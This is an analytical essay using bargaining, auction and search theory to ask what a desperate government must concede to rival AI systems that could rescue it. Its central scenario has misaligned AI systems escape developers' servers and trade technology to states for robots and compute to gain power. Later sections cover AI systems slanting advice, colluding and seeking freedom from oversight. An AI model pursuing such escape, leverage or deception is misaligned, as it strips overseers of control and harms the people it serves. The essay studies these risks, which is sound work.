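# Competition among rival AI systems as a limit on what a desperate principal must concede

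## The situation: a principal facing ruin and AI systems that can rescue it

Writers on AI safety have begun to apply bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from a deal, to deals between people and AI systems. For example, a government or army on the edge of defeat may accept almost any terms from an AI system that could save it. It is less clear whether it would still have to if several AI systems, or several companies that own them, could each save it.

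Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described such a bargain in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In his scenario, misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those of the people they work for, have taken control of the servers they run on. They copy themselves out and approach the leaders of states that lag behind the United States and its allies in AI or stand outside the international order, such as North Korea, or possibly China or Russia. They ask for physical infrastructure and labour to build robots and server farms under their own control. In return they offer technology that would let the state catch up, and they hand some of it over early so that the state can check that it works. They can also tell each leader that "some other country, government, or organization may accept this deal."

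Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. He called the offer a Faustian bargain and hoped that even China or Russia would turn it down. Shulman agreed that one might hope so, but he did not think the offer absurd. The AI systems would give up little by treating a partner well afterwards, so the promise might even be true, and one state's refusal would not stop its neighbour from accepting. He compared the situation to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Most of the people who brought the empire down were locals with grievances against it who allied with the small, better-armed Spanish force. The Spanish gradually subjugated those allies as well.

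This sketch assumes a lot, above all that the AI systems have already beaten their developers' security. The bargaining at its centre requires only a party in trouble, a party able to help, and no court that could hold either of them to the deal.

### The parties and the terms

The principal is the person, government or organisation that engages an AI system to act for it. A desperate principal faces ruin, such as military defeat or loss of power, unless it makes a deal. The rescue is the help that would save it, and the rescuer is an AI system that can provide that help, or the developer that controls such a system. The concession is what the principal gives in return. It could be money, but the worrying concessions are computing power, access to weapons, legal status, freedom from oversight or a claim on future resources.

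The surplus, which the parties bargain over, is the value of the rescue to the principal minus what the rescuer gives up to provide it. A party's outside option is what it would get from its best alternative to the deal.

The rescuer can be either an AI system or its developer. In Shulman's scenario, the AI system has its own goals, bargains for itself, and keeps what it gets, and its developer has lost control of it. In the other case, the developer bargains and the AI system is the product. Mohseni (2026) makes the same distinction in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, which models how humans and AI would divide resources. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party in the bargain is whoever controls it.

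A dispute like the developer's has already occurred. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic kept its restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to firms connected with foreign adversaries (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic rejects latest Pentagon offer*). Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label, and the company sued. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported a win for Anthropic in August, when the company was still fighting a separate designation under a different statute. In late September a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of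 Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic, not Claude, made the demands in this dispute, and it wanted limits on use, whereas Shulman's AI systems want resources. The Pentagon was also far from desperate. In February, The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) relayed a senior official's statement that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been more willing, and that one of the three had already accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. The case is therefore good evidence that developers bargain with governments over terms, but poor evidence of what a desperate government would concede.

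The distinction matters because a state has leverage over a company that it may not have over an AI system. It can sue a developer, cancel its contracts or blacklist it, but none of these measures affects an AI system that controls its own servers. The two cases can also overlap, since a government might sign an ordinary contract with a developer whose AI system is misaligned, though nobody knows it. The developer would collect the fee, and the AI system would gain a foothold, meaning the power it gets from being deployed, regardless of the contract's terms.

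### One rescuer

Suppose ruin is worth 0 to the principal, rescue is worth 100, and helping leaves the rescuer 10 worse off. The surplus from a rescue is then 90. Any concession between 10 and 100 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal would, and the size of the concession within that range depends on how they bargain.

If the rescuer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it asks for 100, or slightly less. The principal gets nothing from refusing, so it accepts, and the rescuer makes a profit of 90. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the theory, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) note that models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power, and they set such models aside as a poor fit for what people usually mean by bargaining. They are also sceptical of ultimatums in general, because the other side can dismiss a "final"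 offer as bluster unless the party making it would gain by carrying out the threat. A rescuer that gave up a profit of 45 because it had wanted 90 would lose by carrying out its threat.

In their main model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to both. If both sides are equally impatient and the offers follow each other quickly, they split the surplus evenly. Each side gains 45, so the principal concedes 55, which covers the rescuer's cost of 10 and its gain of 45.

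Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connect this turn-taking to the older and more abstract Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. The pressure to agree can come from impatience or from the risk that talks break down. In both versions, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as that pressure becomes slight. For a concession *c*, the product here is (100 − *c*)(*c* − 10), which is largest at *c* = 55.

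A government with tanks outside its capital is unlikely to be as patient as its rescuer. In the turn-taking model, a party's share of the surplus shrinks as delay hurts it more. If the principal's discount rate, the rate at which a deal loses value to it as it waits, is nine times the rescuer's, the principal keeps a tenth of the surplus, or 9, and concedes 91. The result is even worse for the principal in the survey's other version, where each side loses a fixed amount for every round without agreement and the side that loses less takes all or nearly all of the surplus, whoever makes the first offer. So 55 is what a desperate principal concedes if it is in no more of a hurry than its rescuer, and there can't be many such principals. Most would concede closer to 100.

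### What a worse fallback does

How much a desperate principal must concede also depends on its fallback, meaning what it is left with if the talks fail and nothing replaces them. So far the fallback has been ruin, worth 0. If it were instead a humiliating armistice worth 40, an ultimatum could extract at most 60, because the principal would prefer the armistice to conceding more. A better fallback also reduces the concession under an even split. With a fallback of *d*, the two sides share 90 − *d* and the principal concedes 55 − *d*/2, which is 35 when *d* is 40.

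Mohseni proves a general result that when humans stand to lose more if bargaining fails, they end up with a smaller share or, at best, the same share. Bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get without a deal, which can be less than it had before the other side appeared.

The AI system offering rescue may have helped cause the ruin. One of Shulman's AI systems releases a pathogen and gives the countermeasure to those who surrender. Competition among states can also worsen a state's position without any attack. A state whose fallback is worth 40 while nobody has the new technology may see it drop to 0 once it expects a hostile neighbour to buy the technology. Its even-split concession then rises from 35 to 55, although the AI system has not improved its offer.

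A fallback differs from an outside option, which the principal must leave the bargain to take. With one rescuer and no other alternative, both are ruin, so the distinction matters only once the principal has somewhere else to go. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared two predictions of how an outside option affects bargaining. The conventional method treats it as the fallback, so an alternative worth 40 would cut the concession from 55 to 35. Their strategic analysis predicts that the concession would stay at 55, because the rescuer knows that a principal expecting to gain 45 by staying would never leave for 40. If the alternative were worth 60, the rescuer would have to match it, and the concession would fall to 40. In their experiment, the strategic prediction did well against the conventional one. A second rescuer would be an outside option of this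 sort, so it would help the principal only if the principal would really go to it.

### What a worse fallback does to caution

The numbers above hold only if the rescuer keeps its promises. Shulman's AI systems promise people good treatment, but those people have no good way of knowing whether the systems mean it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives a reason for distrust that applies even without malice. If one side's power is growing, terms that suit it today may not suit it later, and both sides can foresee this. AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps, and the concession in Shulman's deal speeds up that growth because the state hands over the means to build robots and server farms.

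How much of this risk a principal should accept depends on what it would have without a deal. Suppose it has agreed to the even-split concession, and that a rescuer which cheats leaves it in ruin, with a total of 0. The principal with the armistice concedes 35 and gets 65 if the rescuer keeps its word, so it should sign only if the chance of that is at least 40 in 65, or about 62%. The desperate principal has nothing to lose, so it should sign at any chance above zero.

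That is too stark, as Patel's objection shows, because betrayal by an AI system with a robot army might be much worse than losing a war. If betrayal is worth −100, the desperate principal needs a 69% chance of good faith and the principal with the armistice needs 85%. The table gives the same calculations for other fallbacks, and its last two columns both use even-split terms.

| Principal's fallback | Concession under an ultimatum | Concession under an even split | Chance of good faith needed if betrayal is worth 0 | Chance needed if betrayal is worth −100 |
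|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 25 | 80% | 91% |
| 40 | 60 | 35 | 62% | 85% |
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 36% | 77% |
| 0 (ruin) | 100 | 55 | anything above 0% | 69% |

Further down the table, the fallback gets worse, which makes the principal concede more and take less care about who receives the concessions. Much of the disagreement between Patel and Shulman is about which of the last two columns applies. That probably depends on who is deciding. For a ruler who expects to be shot after a defeat, betrayal may be about as bad as defeat, even if the difference is enormous for everyone else in the country. The AI systems Shulman describes can threaten leaders individually as well as their nations, which makes the reckless column more likely to apply. The ruler would also be conceding things that belong to other people.

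### A second rescuer

In Shulman's scenario, only the states compete; the AI systems act together and play the states off against each other. The question is what changes when a second rescuer can provide the same rescue and wants the concession for itself.

Competition among AI systems may restore the principal's bargaining power. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues similarly that even AI systems far stronger than humans would take less from people who could move to a rival. But desperation may keep competition from working at all, because a principal with no time and no way to check what it is buying cannot use one offer to bargain down another. Even if the rescuers do compete, the result may be bad for the principal, since the system that asks for the least may be the one that gains the most from being given access. The AI systems may also side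 with one another against the principal, which would then face a single seller however many systems there were.

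## The case that competition restores the principal's bargaining power

Suppose two AI systems can provide the same rescue, each at a cost of 10, and only one will get the concession. If one asks for 55, the other can ask for 54 and win the deal, earning 44 instead of nothing. The first system then does better by asking for 53. The losing system gains by slightly undercutting any demand above 10, so the demands stop falling only at 10, where the winner just covers its cost. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither system gains by changing its own demand alone. Economists call this kind of price competition Bertrand competition.

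The principal now keeps 90, twice what it would keep in an even split with a lone rescuer. It still faces ruin without a deal, but that no longer affects what it concedes. A principal that could fall back on an armistice would also concede 10. The principal doesn't have to be patient or good at bargaining, because it only has to pick the lower demand.

### When one rescuer is better than the other

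Real rescuers would differ in how much their help is worth. Suppose the better system's rescue is still worth 100 but its rival's is worth only 70, perhaps because the rival could save the capital but not the eastern provinces. Both still have a cost of 10. The rival can't demand less than its cost, so its best offer leaves the principal with 60. The better system has to leave the principal at least that much, so it can demand up to 40, which is the rival's cost of 10 plus the difference of 30 between the two rescues. If the rival's rescue is worth only 20, its best offer leaves the principal with 10, and the better system can demand 90.

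In general, if the better rescue is worth *V*₁, the rival's is worth *V*₂ and the rival's cost is *c*₂, the principal concedes *c*₂ + (*V*₁ − *V*₂). The principal keeps *V*₂ − *c*₂, the whole surplus the rival could have produced, no matter how good the better rescue is. If the better system improves until its rescue is worth 150 while the rival's stays at 70, the principal still keeps 60, and the concession rises from 40 to 90.

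These figures assume that the better system demands as much as the rival's presence allows. A principal with some bargaining power of its own may do better. If it would then get more from the better system than the rival offers, the rival's offer does not improve its deal, as in the strategic analysis of Binmore and colleagues. The table applies this rule to three kinds of bargaining and assumes that the rival's offer at cost stays open while the principal talks to the better system.

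| Value of the rival's rescue | What the rival's best offer leaves the principal | Concession under an ultimatum | Concession if the principal is nine times as impatient | Concession under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 100 | 91 | 55 |
| 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| 40 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| 70 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A principal in a great hurry gains the most from a good rival. If the rival's rescue is worth 70, the principal's concession falls from 91 to 40, but the principal gains almost nothing if the rival's rescue is worth only 20.

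The case for competition therefore depends more on how far the second-best AI system lags behind the best than on the number of systems. Five more systems whose rescues are worth 20 would leave the concession under an ultimatum at 90, while improving one of them from 20 to 70 would cut it to 40. A third system lowers the concession only if it is better than the second, although it is also useful as a spare if one of the others drops out. A rescue that would arrive after the capital has fallen is worth nothing, however capable the system.

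### What an extra rescuer is worth

So far the principal has known what a rescue costs each rescuer. In practice it would have to guess, and a skilled negotiator might do better than a clumsy one by judging which demands to refuse. In *Auctions versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) compared the value of that skill with the value of one more competitor. In their model, the owner of a company can either auction it with no reserve price (the minimum the owner will accept) or conduct the best possible negotiation with one fewer bidder. When each bidder's private information is independent of the others', the auction always brings in more. They concluded that negotiating skill is worth little compared with additional competition.

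The principal is a buyer and the company's owner is a seller, so the same argument applies with the roles reversed. Suppose the rescue is worth 100 to the principal, and a rescuer's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. Only the rescuer knows its cost. A principal with one rescuer and all the bargaining power would make a single final offer. The rescuer accepts an offer of *p* with probability *p*/100, and the principal then keeps 100 − *p*, so the principal's average gain is *p*(100 − *p*)/100. The best offer is 50, which yields 25 on average. Half the time the rescuer's cost is above 50, so the rescuer refuses and the principal is ruined.

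A principal with two rescuers and no negotiating skill can simply let them undercut each other. The rescuer with the lower cost wins by demanding the other's cost, which averages about 67. The principal is always rescued and keeps about 33 on average, compared with 25 for the skilled negotiator with one rescuer. Adding a third rescuer also helps more than negotiating skill does. A principal that faces two rescuers and refuses any demand above 50 gains about 42 on average, while one that faces three and refuses nothing gains 50.

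The result particularly suits a desperate principal. Much of the skill in this comparison consists of refusing to deal beyond some limit, and a party that faces ruin can hardly do that, because its rescuers would probably call the bluff. Bulow and Klemperer stress in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (1994), an earlier version of the paper, that the auction is better for the seller even though the seller gives up all its negotiating power, including the power to withdraw the company from sale. A desperate principal has lost that power anyway. In the same version, they also find that holding the auction immediately is better than negotiating first and keeping the right to hold an auction with more bidders later.

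A market for rescues might not meet the theorem's conditions, however. The theorem assumes that the bidders are equally promising before anyone learns their private information. In the example above, an extra rescuer whose cost is known to be 95 would be a poor substitute for a skilled negotiator, because the undercutting would usually stop at 95 and leave the principal with 5. The theorem also assumes that the bidders' information is independent. If it is affiliated, which roughly means that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely, the theorem holds only with restrictions on how the seller may negotiate. Rescuers that run on similar hardware and plan for the same war would probably have related costs, so the restricted version seems more relevant here.

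To make a credible offer, a rescuer might also have to spend computing power on a demonstration and reveal what it can do. The rival whose rescue is worth 70 would lose to the better system and get nothing in return. If it foresees this, it may not bid, and the better system can demand 100 again. *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?* (Bulow and Klemperer, 2009) compares a simple auction with a process in which potential bidders decide in turn whether to enter, when entry is costly. The sequential process is more efficient, but an early bidder can make a pre-emptive offer that keeps others out, which shifts gains from the seller to the buyers. The auction usually earns the seller more because it attracts more entrants.

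Roberts and Sweeting (2013), in *When Should Sellers Use Auctions?*, found an important exception. If stronger bidders are more likely to enter, a simple turn-by-turn process can leave both buyers and sellers much better off than the usual auction. They illustrated this with figures estimated from United States Forest Service timber auctions. The best way to run a contest between rescuers therefore depends on which ones would enter. A principal could also subsidise a reluctant bidder. In the running example, the rival's presence cuts the concession under an ultimatum from 100 to 40, so the principal would gain by paying any amount less than 60 to get a rival to take part, even one that is sure to lose.

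### Several proposers and one responder

The theory predicts that rescuers will compete away nearly everything they could have gained, and people in laboratory experiments behave this way. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) reports on a bargaining game and a market game played in all four cities. In the bargaining game, one proposer suggested to one responder how to divide a sum worth about $10, and if the responder refused, neither got anything. In the market game, nine proposers made offers to one responder at the same time. The responder could accept or refuse the best offer, and the losing proposers got nothing. Each game lasted ten rounds, so the players could learn.

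If everyone cares only about money, a lone proposer should keep almost the whole sum, while nine competing proposers should offer almost all of it. With nine proposers, offers did converge on nearly the whole sum in all four countries, and no difference between the countries affected what people earned. The prediction for lone proposers failed in every country. They typically offered 40% to 50%, responders rejected a substantial number of offers, and behaviour varied between countries.

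These responders got less than half of the sum when there was one proposer and nearly all of it when there were nine. A desperate principal might gain even more from competition, because it starts in a worse position. Responders in the bargaining game could reject a stingy offer and lose only a few dollars, and proposers knew it, whereas a government close to defeat would lose everything by rejecting its only rescuer.

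The unfairness of the result did not stop the competition. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity*, a 1998 article mainly about where fairness does affect markets, reports the same pattern for competitive experimental markets in general. These markets usually reach the competitive outcome within a few periods, even when one side ends up with all the gains.

These experiments still differ greatly from a rescue. They had nine proposers, and there might be only two rescuers. The proposers were all equally able to make a good offer, they made their offers simultaneously, and the experimenters guaranteed that a winning offer would pay out. Most importantly, the proposers had several rounds to learn that a modest offer loses, whereas a state may need rescuing only once.

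### Rival lenders to African governments

Foreign aid provides a test with higher stakes. Governments short of money have long had to accept policy conditions, such as cutting their deficits, privatising state companies or fighting corruption, in return for World Bank loans. China and several Arab states lend to many of the same governments with few or no such conditions. The test is whether their presence makes the World Bank ask for less.

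Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, examined 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that countries with Chinese assistance received World Bank loans with significantly fewer conditions. According to his 2015 working paper of the same title, he related the average number of conditions per World Bank project in each country and year to the aid that each donor had promised the country the year before. The regressions adjust for the country's income, growth, debt, form of government and UN voting record, among other things, and for fixed differences between countries and years.

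Angola is a good example of the mechanism. When its civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) planned to finance reconstruction if the government liberalised its markets, became more transparent about its finances and stopped using oil as collateral for short-term loans. Before Angola had met these demands, China offered a $2 billion loan backed by oil and repayable over 17 years. Angola accepted the loan and refused the reforms. Egypt evidently valued freedom from conditions highly, because after President Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011 it turned down a $3 billion loan from the IMF and the World Bank and took a $1 billion grant without conditions from Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

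In these two cases the government left, which shows that the outside option was real. The statistical result is about governments that stayed and got better terms. In the published abstract, Hernandez reports 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. In the working paper, the figure is 16% fewer for an increase of one log point, which means about 2.7 times as much aid. The log point is probably the right unit for both, since the regressions use the logarithm of aid, and it implies a much smaller effect than the percentage point would.

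Aid from the major Western governments and Japan had no such effect, and in the few cases where it made a difference, the World Bank asked for more conditions. Hernandez had expected this, because these governments are among the World Bank's most influential members and are unlikely to undercut it. Before China arrived, an African government could therefore have half a dozen large lenders and still face something close to a single seller of credit.

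The unadjusted averages suggest that rival lenders helped poorer countries less, though those countries presumably needed the loans more. Among middle-income countries, those that received more than the average amount from the new donors had 14.6 conditions per World Bank project, compared with 24.1 for the others. Among low-income countries, the difference was less than one condition. One possible reason is that low-income countries still had to have a World Bank loan as well as the new donors' money. The Democratic Republic of the Congo faced this problem in 2008. It cut a Chinese minerals deal from $9.2 billion to $3 billion because the full deal would have disqualified it from large-scale debt relief from the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors.

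Overall, the evidence weakly supports the case for competition. The effect of Chinese aid disappears in one version of the working paper's regressions that omits statistically insignificant control variables. Counting conditions gives trivial and painful ones equal weight, and the figures for Chinese aid come from media reports. Clarke and Dolan (2020) found that Chinese bilateral aid did not affect how strict the World Bank's conditions were. Maroof, in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, also questions whether the finding extends beyond Africa.

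### Competition between advisers

A principal also depends on its rescuer for advice. It may have to ask an AI system whether the war is lost, or which plan is most likely to win it, and a misaligned AI could slant the answer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition can solve this problem. In the paper's model, someone who consults several AI systems, each misaligned in a different way, can do about as well as someone with a single perfectly aligned system.

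The model is a game in which several AI providers move first and one user responds. The user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and the game has five steps:

1. All the providers commit at the same time to conversation rules, which fix how their systems will answer anything the user might say.
2. The user sees all the rules and decides how to question the systems.
3. A particular case arises. The user observes some of the facts, and the systems observe others.
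4. The user talks to each system separately.
5. The user chooses an action. Everyone, including the providers, gets a payoff that depends on the action and the state of the world.

No provider has to share the user's goals. The requirement, which Collina and colleagues call approximate market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) the payoff of provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ that are at least zero and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

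|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

The number ε measures the gap between the user's goals and the closest weighted average of the providers' goals. Geometrically, the user's goals have to lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' goals, which is the set of all such averages.

With two actions and one patient, the condition can be drawn in two dimensions. The following numbers illustrate a case that Collina and colleagues describe in words. A doctor is choosing between drugs X and Y. For this patient, X is worth 0.5 to her and Y is worth 0.6, so her goals are the point (0.5, 0.6). One AI system belongs to the maker of X. Its goals include the patient's benefit, but it adds 0.2 for its maker's drug and subtracts 0.2 for the competitor's, which puts it at (0.7, 0.4). The system that belongs to the maker of Y has the opposite bias and sits at (0.3, 0.8). Both systems are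 badly misaligned, but the doctor's point is exactly halfway along the line between them, which is their convex hull.

If the maker of X owned both systems, their values for X and Y might be (0.7, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.2). Every weighted average of these pairs puts X above Y, and adding the same constant to both numbers doesn't change that order. No weighted average could therefore match the doctor's preference for Y, even with a third system that had the same bias.

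Rivalry produces honest advice in the balanced case because one of the systems always gains from telling the truth. Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe X to a patient for whom Y is better. The system from Y's maker gets a payoff of 0.3 if it stays silent and 0.8 if it explains that Y is better. When X is the better drug, the system from X's maker has the incentive to speak up.

The general proof starts from any Nash equilibrium among the providers and has one of them switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned system would follow. The user would then learn her best action and take it, whichever provider switched. No provider gains by switching in equilibrium, so the weighted average of their payoffs does not rise. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff both before and after the switch, so her equilibrium payoff is already within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would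 give her.

This argument proves the first theorem, which requires that a perfectly aligned system could teach the user exactly which action is best. The second theorem requires only that the user learn roughly how good each action is, but she has to report her estimates honestly in every round and choose somewhat randomly, with better actions more likely. Her information and the systems' information must also be substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful. Errors in her estimates and the randomness of her choice weaken the guarantee somewhat further.

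The second guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. Payoffs in the model run from 0 to 1. With two actions, the formulas give a worst-case bound of about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the error in the user's estimates below 0.1 with 90% reliability. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The third theorem describes a situation closer to a government choosing a rescuer. The user evaluates all the systems, selects the one that would serve her best on average, and talks only to that one. She again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her, and this theorem needs no assumption about how the facts are distributed or how much she could learn. Any provider could win the contract by offering the perfectly aligned rule. If the user were doing much worse than she would under that rule, at least one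 provider would prefer to offer it. This resembles the undercutting between rescuers, except that the providers improve their advice instead of lowering a demand.

Having several advisers is not enough by itself. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the initial odds anyway. The defence lawyer identifies every innocent defendant but also passes off half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 out of a possible 2. A prosecutor who knew what the defence lawyer was doing would gain by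 exposing the hidden guilty defendants, which would raise the judge's average to 2.

### Whether real AI systems meet the condition

Collina and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the goals of AI systems can surround a person's goals in this way. For film ratings, they compared the average human rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset with ratings from 100 versions of a language model, each given a different wording of the same instructions. The best weighted combination of versions had about 75% lower mean squared error than the best single version. For ethical judgements on 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, the error fell by about 52%, but the "human" in that experiment was a language model instructed to answer like an ordinary person.

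The third test compared real people's answers to American opinion polls with those of nine language models. It used 50 randomly sampled respondents for each of the four survey panels reported, which covered different topics. The best combination of models consistently came closer to the respondents' answers than the best single model did. The weights mattered, because a simple average did poorly in the film and ethics experiments, and for films did even worse than the best single version.

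These results make the condition more plausible, but the theorems depend on the largest error over every action and state, and the experiments report only average error. A combination could match a person's film ratings well on average and still be badly wrong about a few films. In a rescue, a few such errors could be the ones that matter. The experiments also tested only whether the goals lined up, using language models that weren't competing for anything.

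Collina and colleagues simulated the game in which the user selects one system, using small payoff tables and up to six AI systems. The user never did worse than the theorem's bound and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second system was enough to improve the user's results significantly. But competition does not always improve those results when the convex-hull condition fails, according to the abstract of the version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

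### What the model leaves out

The AI systems in this model compete by giving information. They make no demands, and the user gives them nothing except influence over her action. The theorems therefore address the danger that a principal makes a bad decision because its AI system misled it. They don't show that a rescuer would settle for a small concession.

The convex-hull condition can still help in thinking about concessions. Biases cancel when one provider's gain is another's loss, as with the two drug makers. Rescuers that each want computing power or weapons for themselves conflict in this way. But if every rescuer wants AI systems in general to be free of human oversight, and the principal wants to keep it, every weighted average of the rescuers' goals favours ending oversight. Adding more rescuers of the same kind would not change that.

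The model also leaves out collusion. The providers choose their rules once, and the equilibrium requires only that no provider could gain by changing its rule alone, so they can't make agreements or retaliate later. When the condition holds exactly, they would have little reason to collude over advice, since anything that hurts the user must also hurt at least one provider whose goals carry weight in the average. They might have a reason if they could share something outside the model, such as a concession.

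Another strong assumption is commitment, meaning that a provider can't change its system's conduct once the user has chosen. Collina and colleagues defend this as a fair description of current AI models, which retain little between sessions and have fixed weights that are expensive to train. They acknowledge that it will fit less well as AI agents change over time. The assumption fits Shulman's scenario badly, because the AI systems in it control their own servers and could change their behaviour as soon as they had what they wanted.

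Finally, the user has plenty of time. She sees every conversation rule before any case arises, works out how well each would serve her, and draws the correct conclusions from everything the systems tell her. In the version where she selects a single system, Collina and colleagues suggest she might do this during an evaluation period before signing a contract. A government with tanks outside its capital would have to choose without an evaluation period.

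## The case that a desperate buyer cannot make rescuers compete

Rescuers undercut each other only if the principal can use one offer to bargain down another. A government with days left may not have time to do that, even if a dozen AI systems could save it. Each rescuer can then bargain as though it were the only one, without colluding.

### Offers that expire

The figures for competing rescuers depend on a rival's offer staying open while the principal talks to someone else. Suppose instead that every offer lapses within an hour and a new rescuer takes a day to answer. Systems A and B can each provide a rescue worth 100 at a cost of 10. A principal that turns A down may not reach B in time. If it does, A's offer has lapsed, so it faces B alone and can't expect better terms than it could have had from A. It concedes 100 under an ultimatum, 91 if it is nine times as impatient as the rescuer,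 and 55 under an even split. It would concede the same amounts if B didn't exist. An open offer from B would cut all three to 10.

Rescuers have good reason to make their offers expire quickly, since the principal can show an open offer to a competitor. But the doubts that Binmore and colleagues raised about ultimatums also apply to deadlines. A rescuer that would still profit from a deal tomorrow will probably accept one then. The deadlines that matter are the ones nobody can extend, such as those set by the enemy's arrival or by the time needed to install and test a system. If the principal has time to test only one rescuer, it has only one usable offer.

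### A small cost of asking

Even a principal with time to approach several rescuers may gain nothing by doing so. Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, studied a market with many identical shops, where a customer can visit one shop per period. A customer who dislikes the price can try another shop in the next period, but searching is a nuisance. After a finite time, every shop charges the price that maximises the shops' joint profits, as a monopolist would, rather than the competitive price.

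*Firm pricing with consumer search* (Anderson and Renault, 2016) gives a short version of the argument that also works for rescuers. Suppose there are twenty equally good rescuers, each with a cost of 10. The principal hears one rescuer's demand for free, but approaching each further rescuer costs it 2 in delay and the risk of a leak.

1. Suppose every rescuer demands 10, and the principal expects this.
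2. The rescuer it is talking to demands 11.50 instead. Going elsewhere would save 1.50 and cost 2, so the principal accepts.
3. Every rescuer can work this out, so they all demand 11.50, and the principal comes to expect that.
4. The rescuer it is talking to can now demand 13 for the same reason.
5. The argument works again at every level below 100. It stops there because the principal would refuse to concede more than the rescue is worth.

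Undercutting doesn't bring the demands down. A rescuer that asked for only 60 would win no extra business, because the principal has no reason to expect the lower demand and would have to pay for an approach before learning of it. This holds regardless of the number of rescuers. A lower cost of asking makes each step smaller, but demands still rise to 100. If the first approach is costly too, the market can disappear, since nobody would pay to hear a demand for everything they stand to gain.

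Diamond cautioned that the exact price depends heavily on his assumptions, including that a shop's share of customers doesn't depend on its past prices. Shops that worry about their reputation would charge less, though he doubted that they would go all the way down to the competitive price. A rescuer might demand less for the same reason if it hopes to work for other governments, but not if it expects this concession to free it from needing customers.

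The principal can also escape by collecting offers at the same time. If rescuers know that the principal will get two offers before choosing, they have to compete, and their demands fall to 10. The principal spends 2 to save 90. But a principal that is sure of this outcome has no reason to pay for the second offer, and if rescuers expect it to skip that offer, their demands go back up. Anderson and Renault explain that in such markets, either everyone asks once and pays the monopoly price, or some buyers ask twice while others don't, and prices vary. In the second case, adding sellers doesn't increase competition, because each seller still expects to face at most one competitor for any buyer.

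A government could avoid this trap by publicly binding itself to collect two offers, but procurement rules commonly waive competitive bidding in an emergency.

### When the rescuers do the approaching

Search costs matter less if rescuers announce their terms themselves. Anderson and Renault consider two sellers, each of which can pay to tell every buyer its price. Neither seller always announces, because if both did, competition would keep them from recovering what they spent on announcing.

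For two equally good rescuers, their formulas give a concession that depends on the cost of making a public offer. If an offer costs 9, each rescuer makes one 80% of the time, and the principal concedes about 42 on average. If it costs 45 or more, neither makes one, and the concession is 100 again. As the cost approaches zero, the concession approaches 10.

Diamond's argument is much weaker in Shulman's scenario, where the AI systems contact the leaders. A state that receives unsolicited offers from two rival systems hardly has to search. But the offers must be believable, and the demonstrations needed to make them so may be the largest burden.

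### Changing rescuers halfway

Suppose the principal does get two systems to bid, and agrees to concede 10 to the winner. A few weeks later, the winner is running the principal's air defences. Switching to the other system would now do the principal harm worth 40, through lost time and exposure. The winner can therefore reopen the terms and demand up to 50, which is the 10 its rival would ask for plus the 40 in harm from switching.

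Both systems might foresee this and compete for the position at the start. The winner expects to receive 50 and give up 10, so it could offer the principal up to 40 in free help without losing out. If it gave the full 40, the principal's net concession would still be 10. But the principal would have to get the free help before it became dependent, and recognise the later demand as part of the deal.

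### A rescuer that can sell to the enemy

Rescuers undercut each other because the one that loses the contract gets nothing. That changes if the loser can work for the principal's enemy instead. Suppose the enemy would concede 30 for either system's help, leaving that system a profit of 20. Then neither system will rescue the principal for less than 30.

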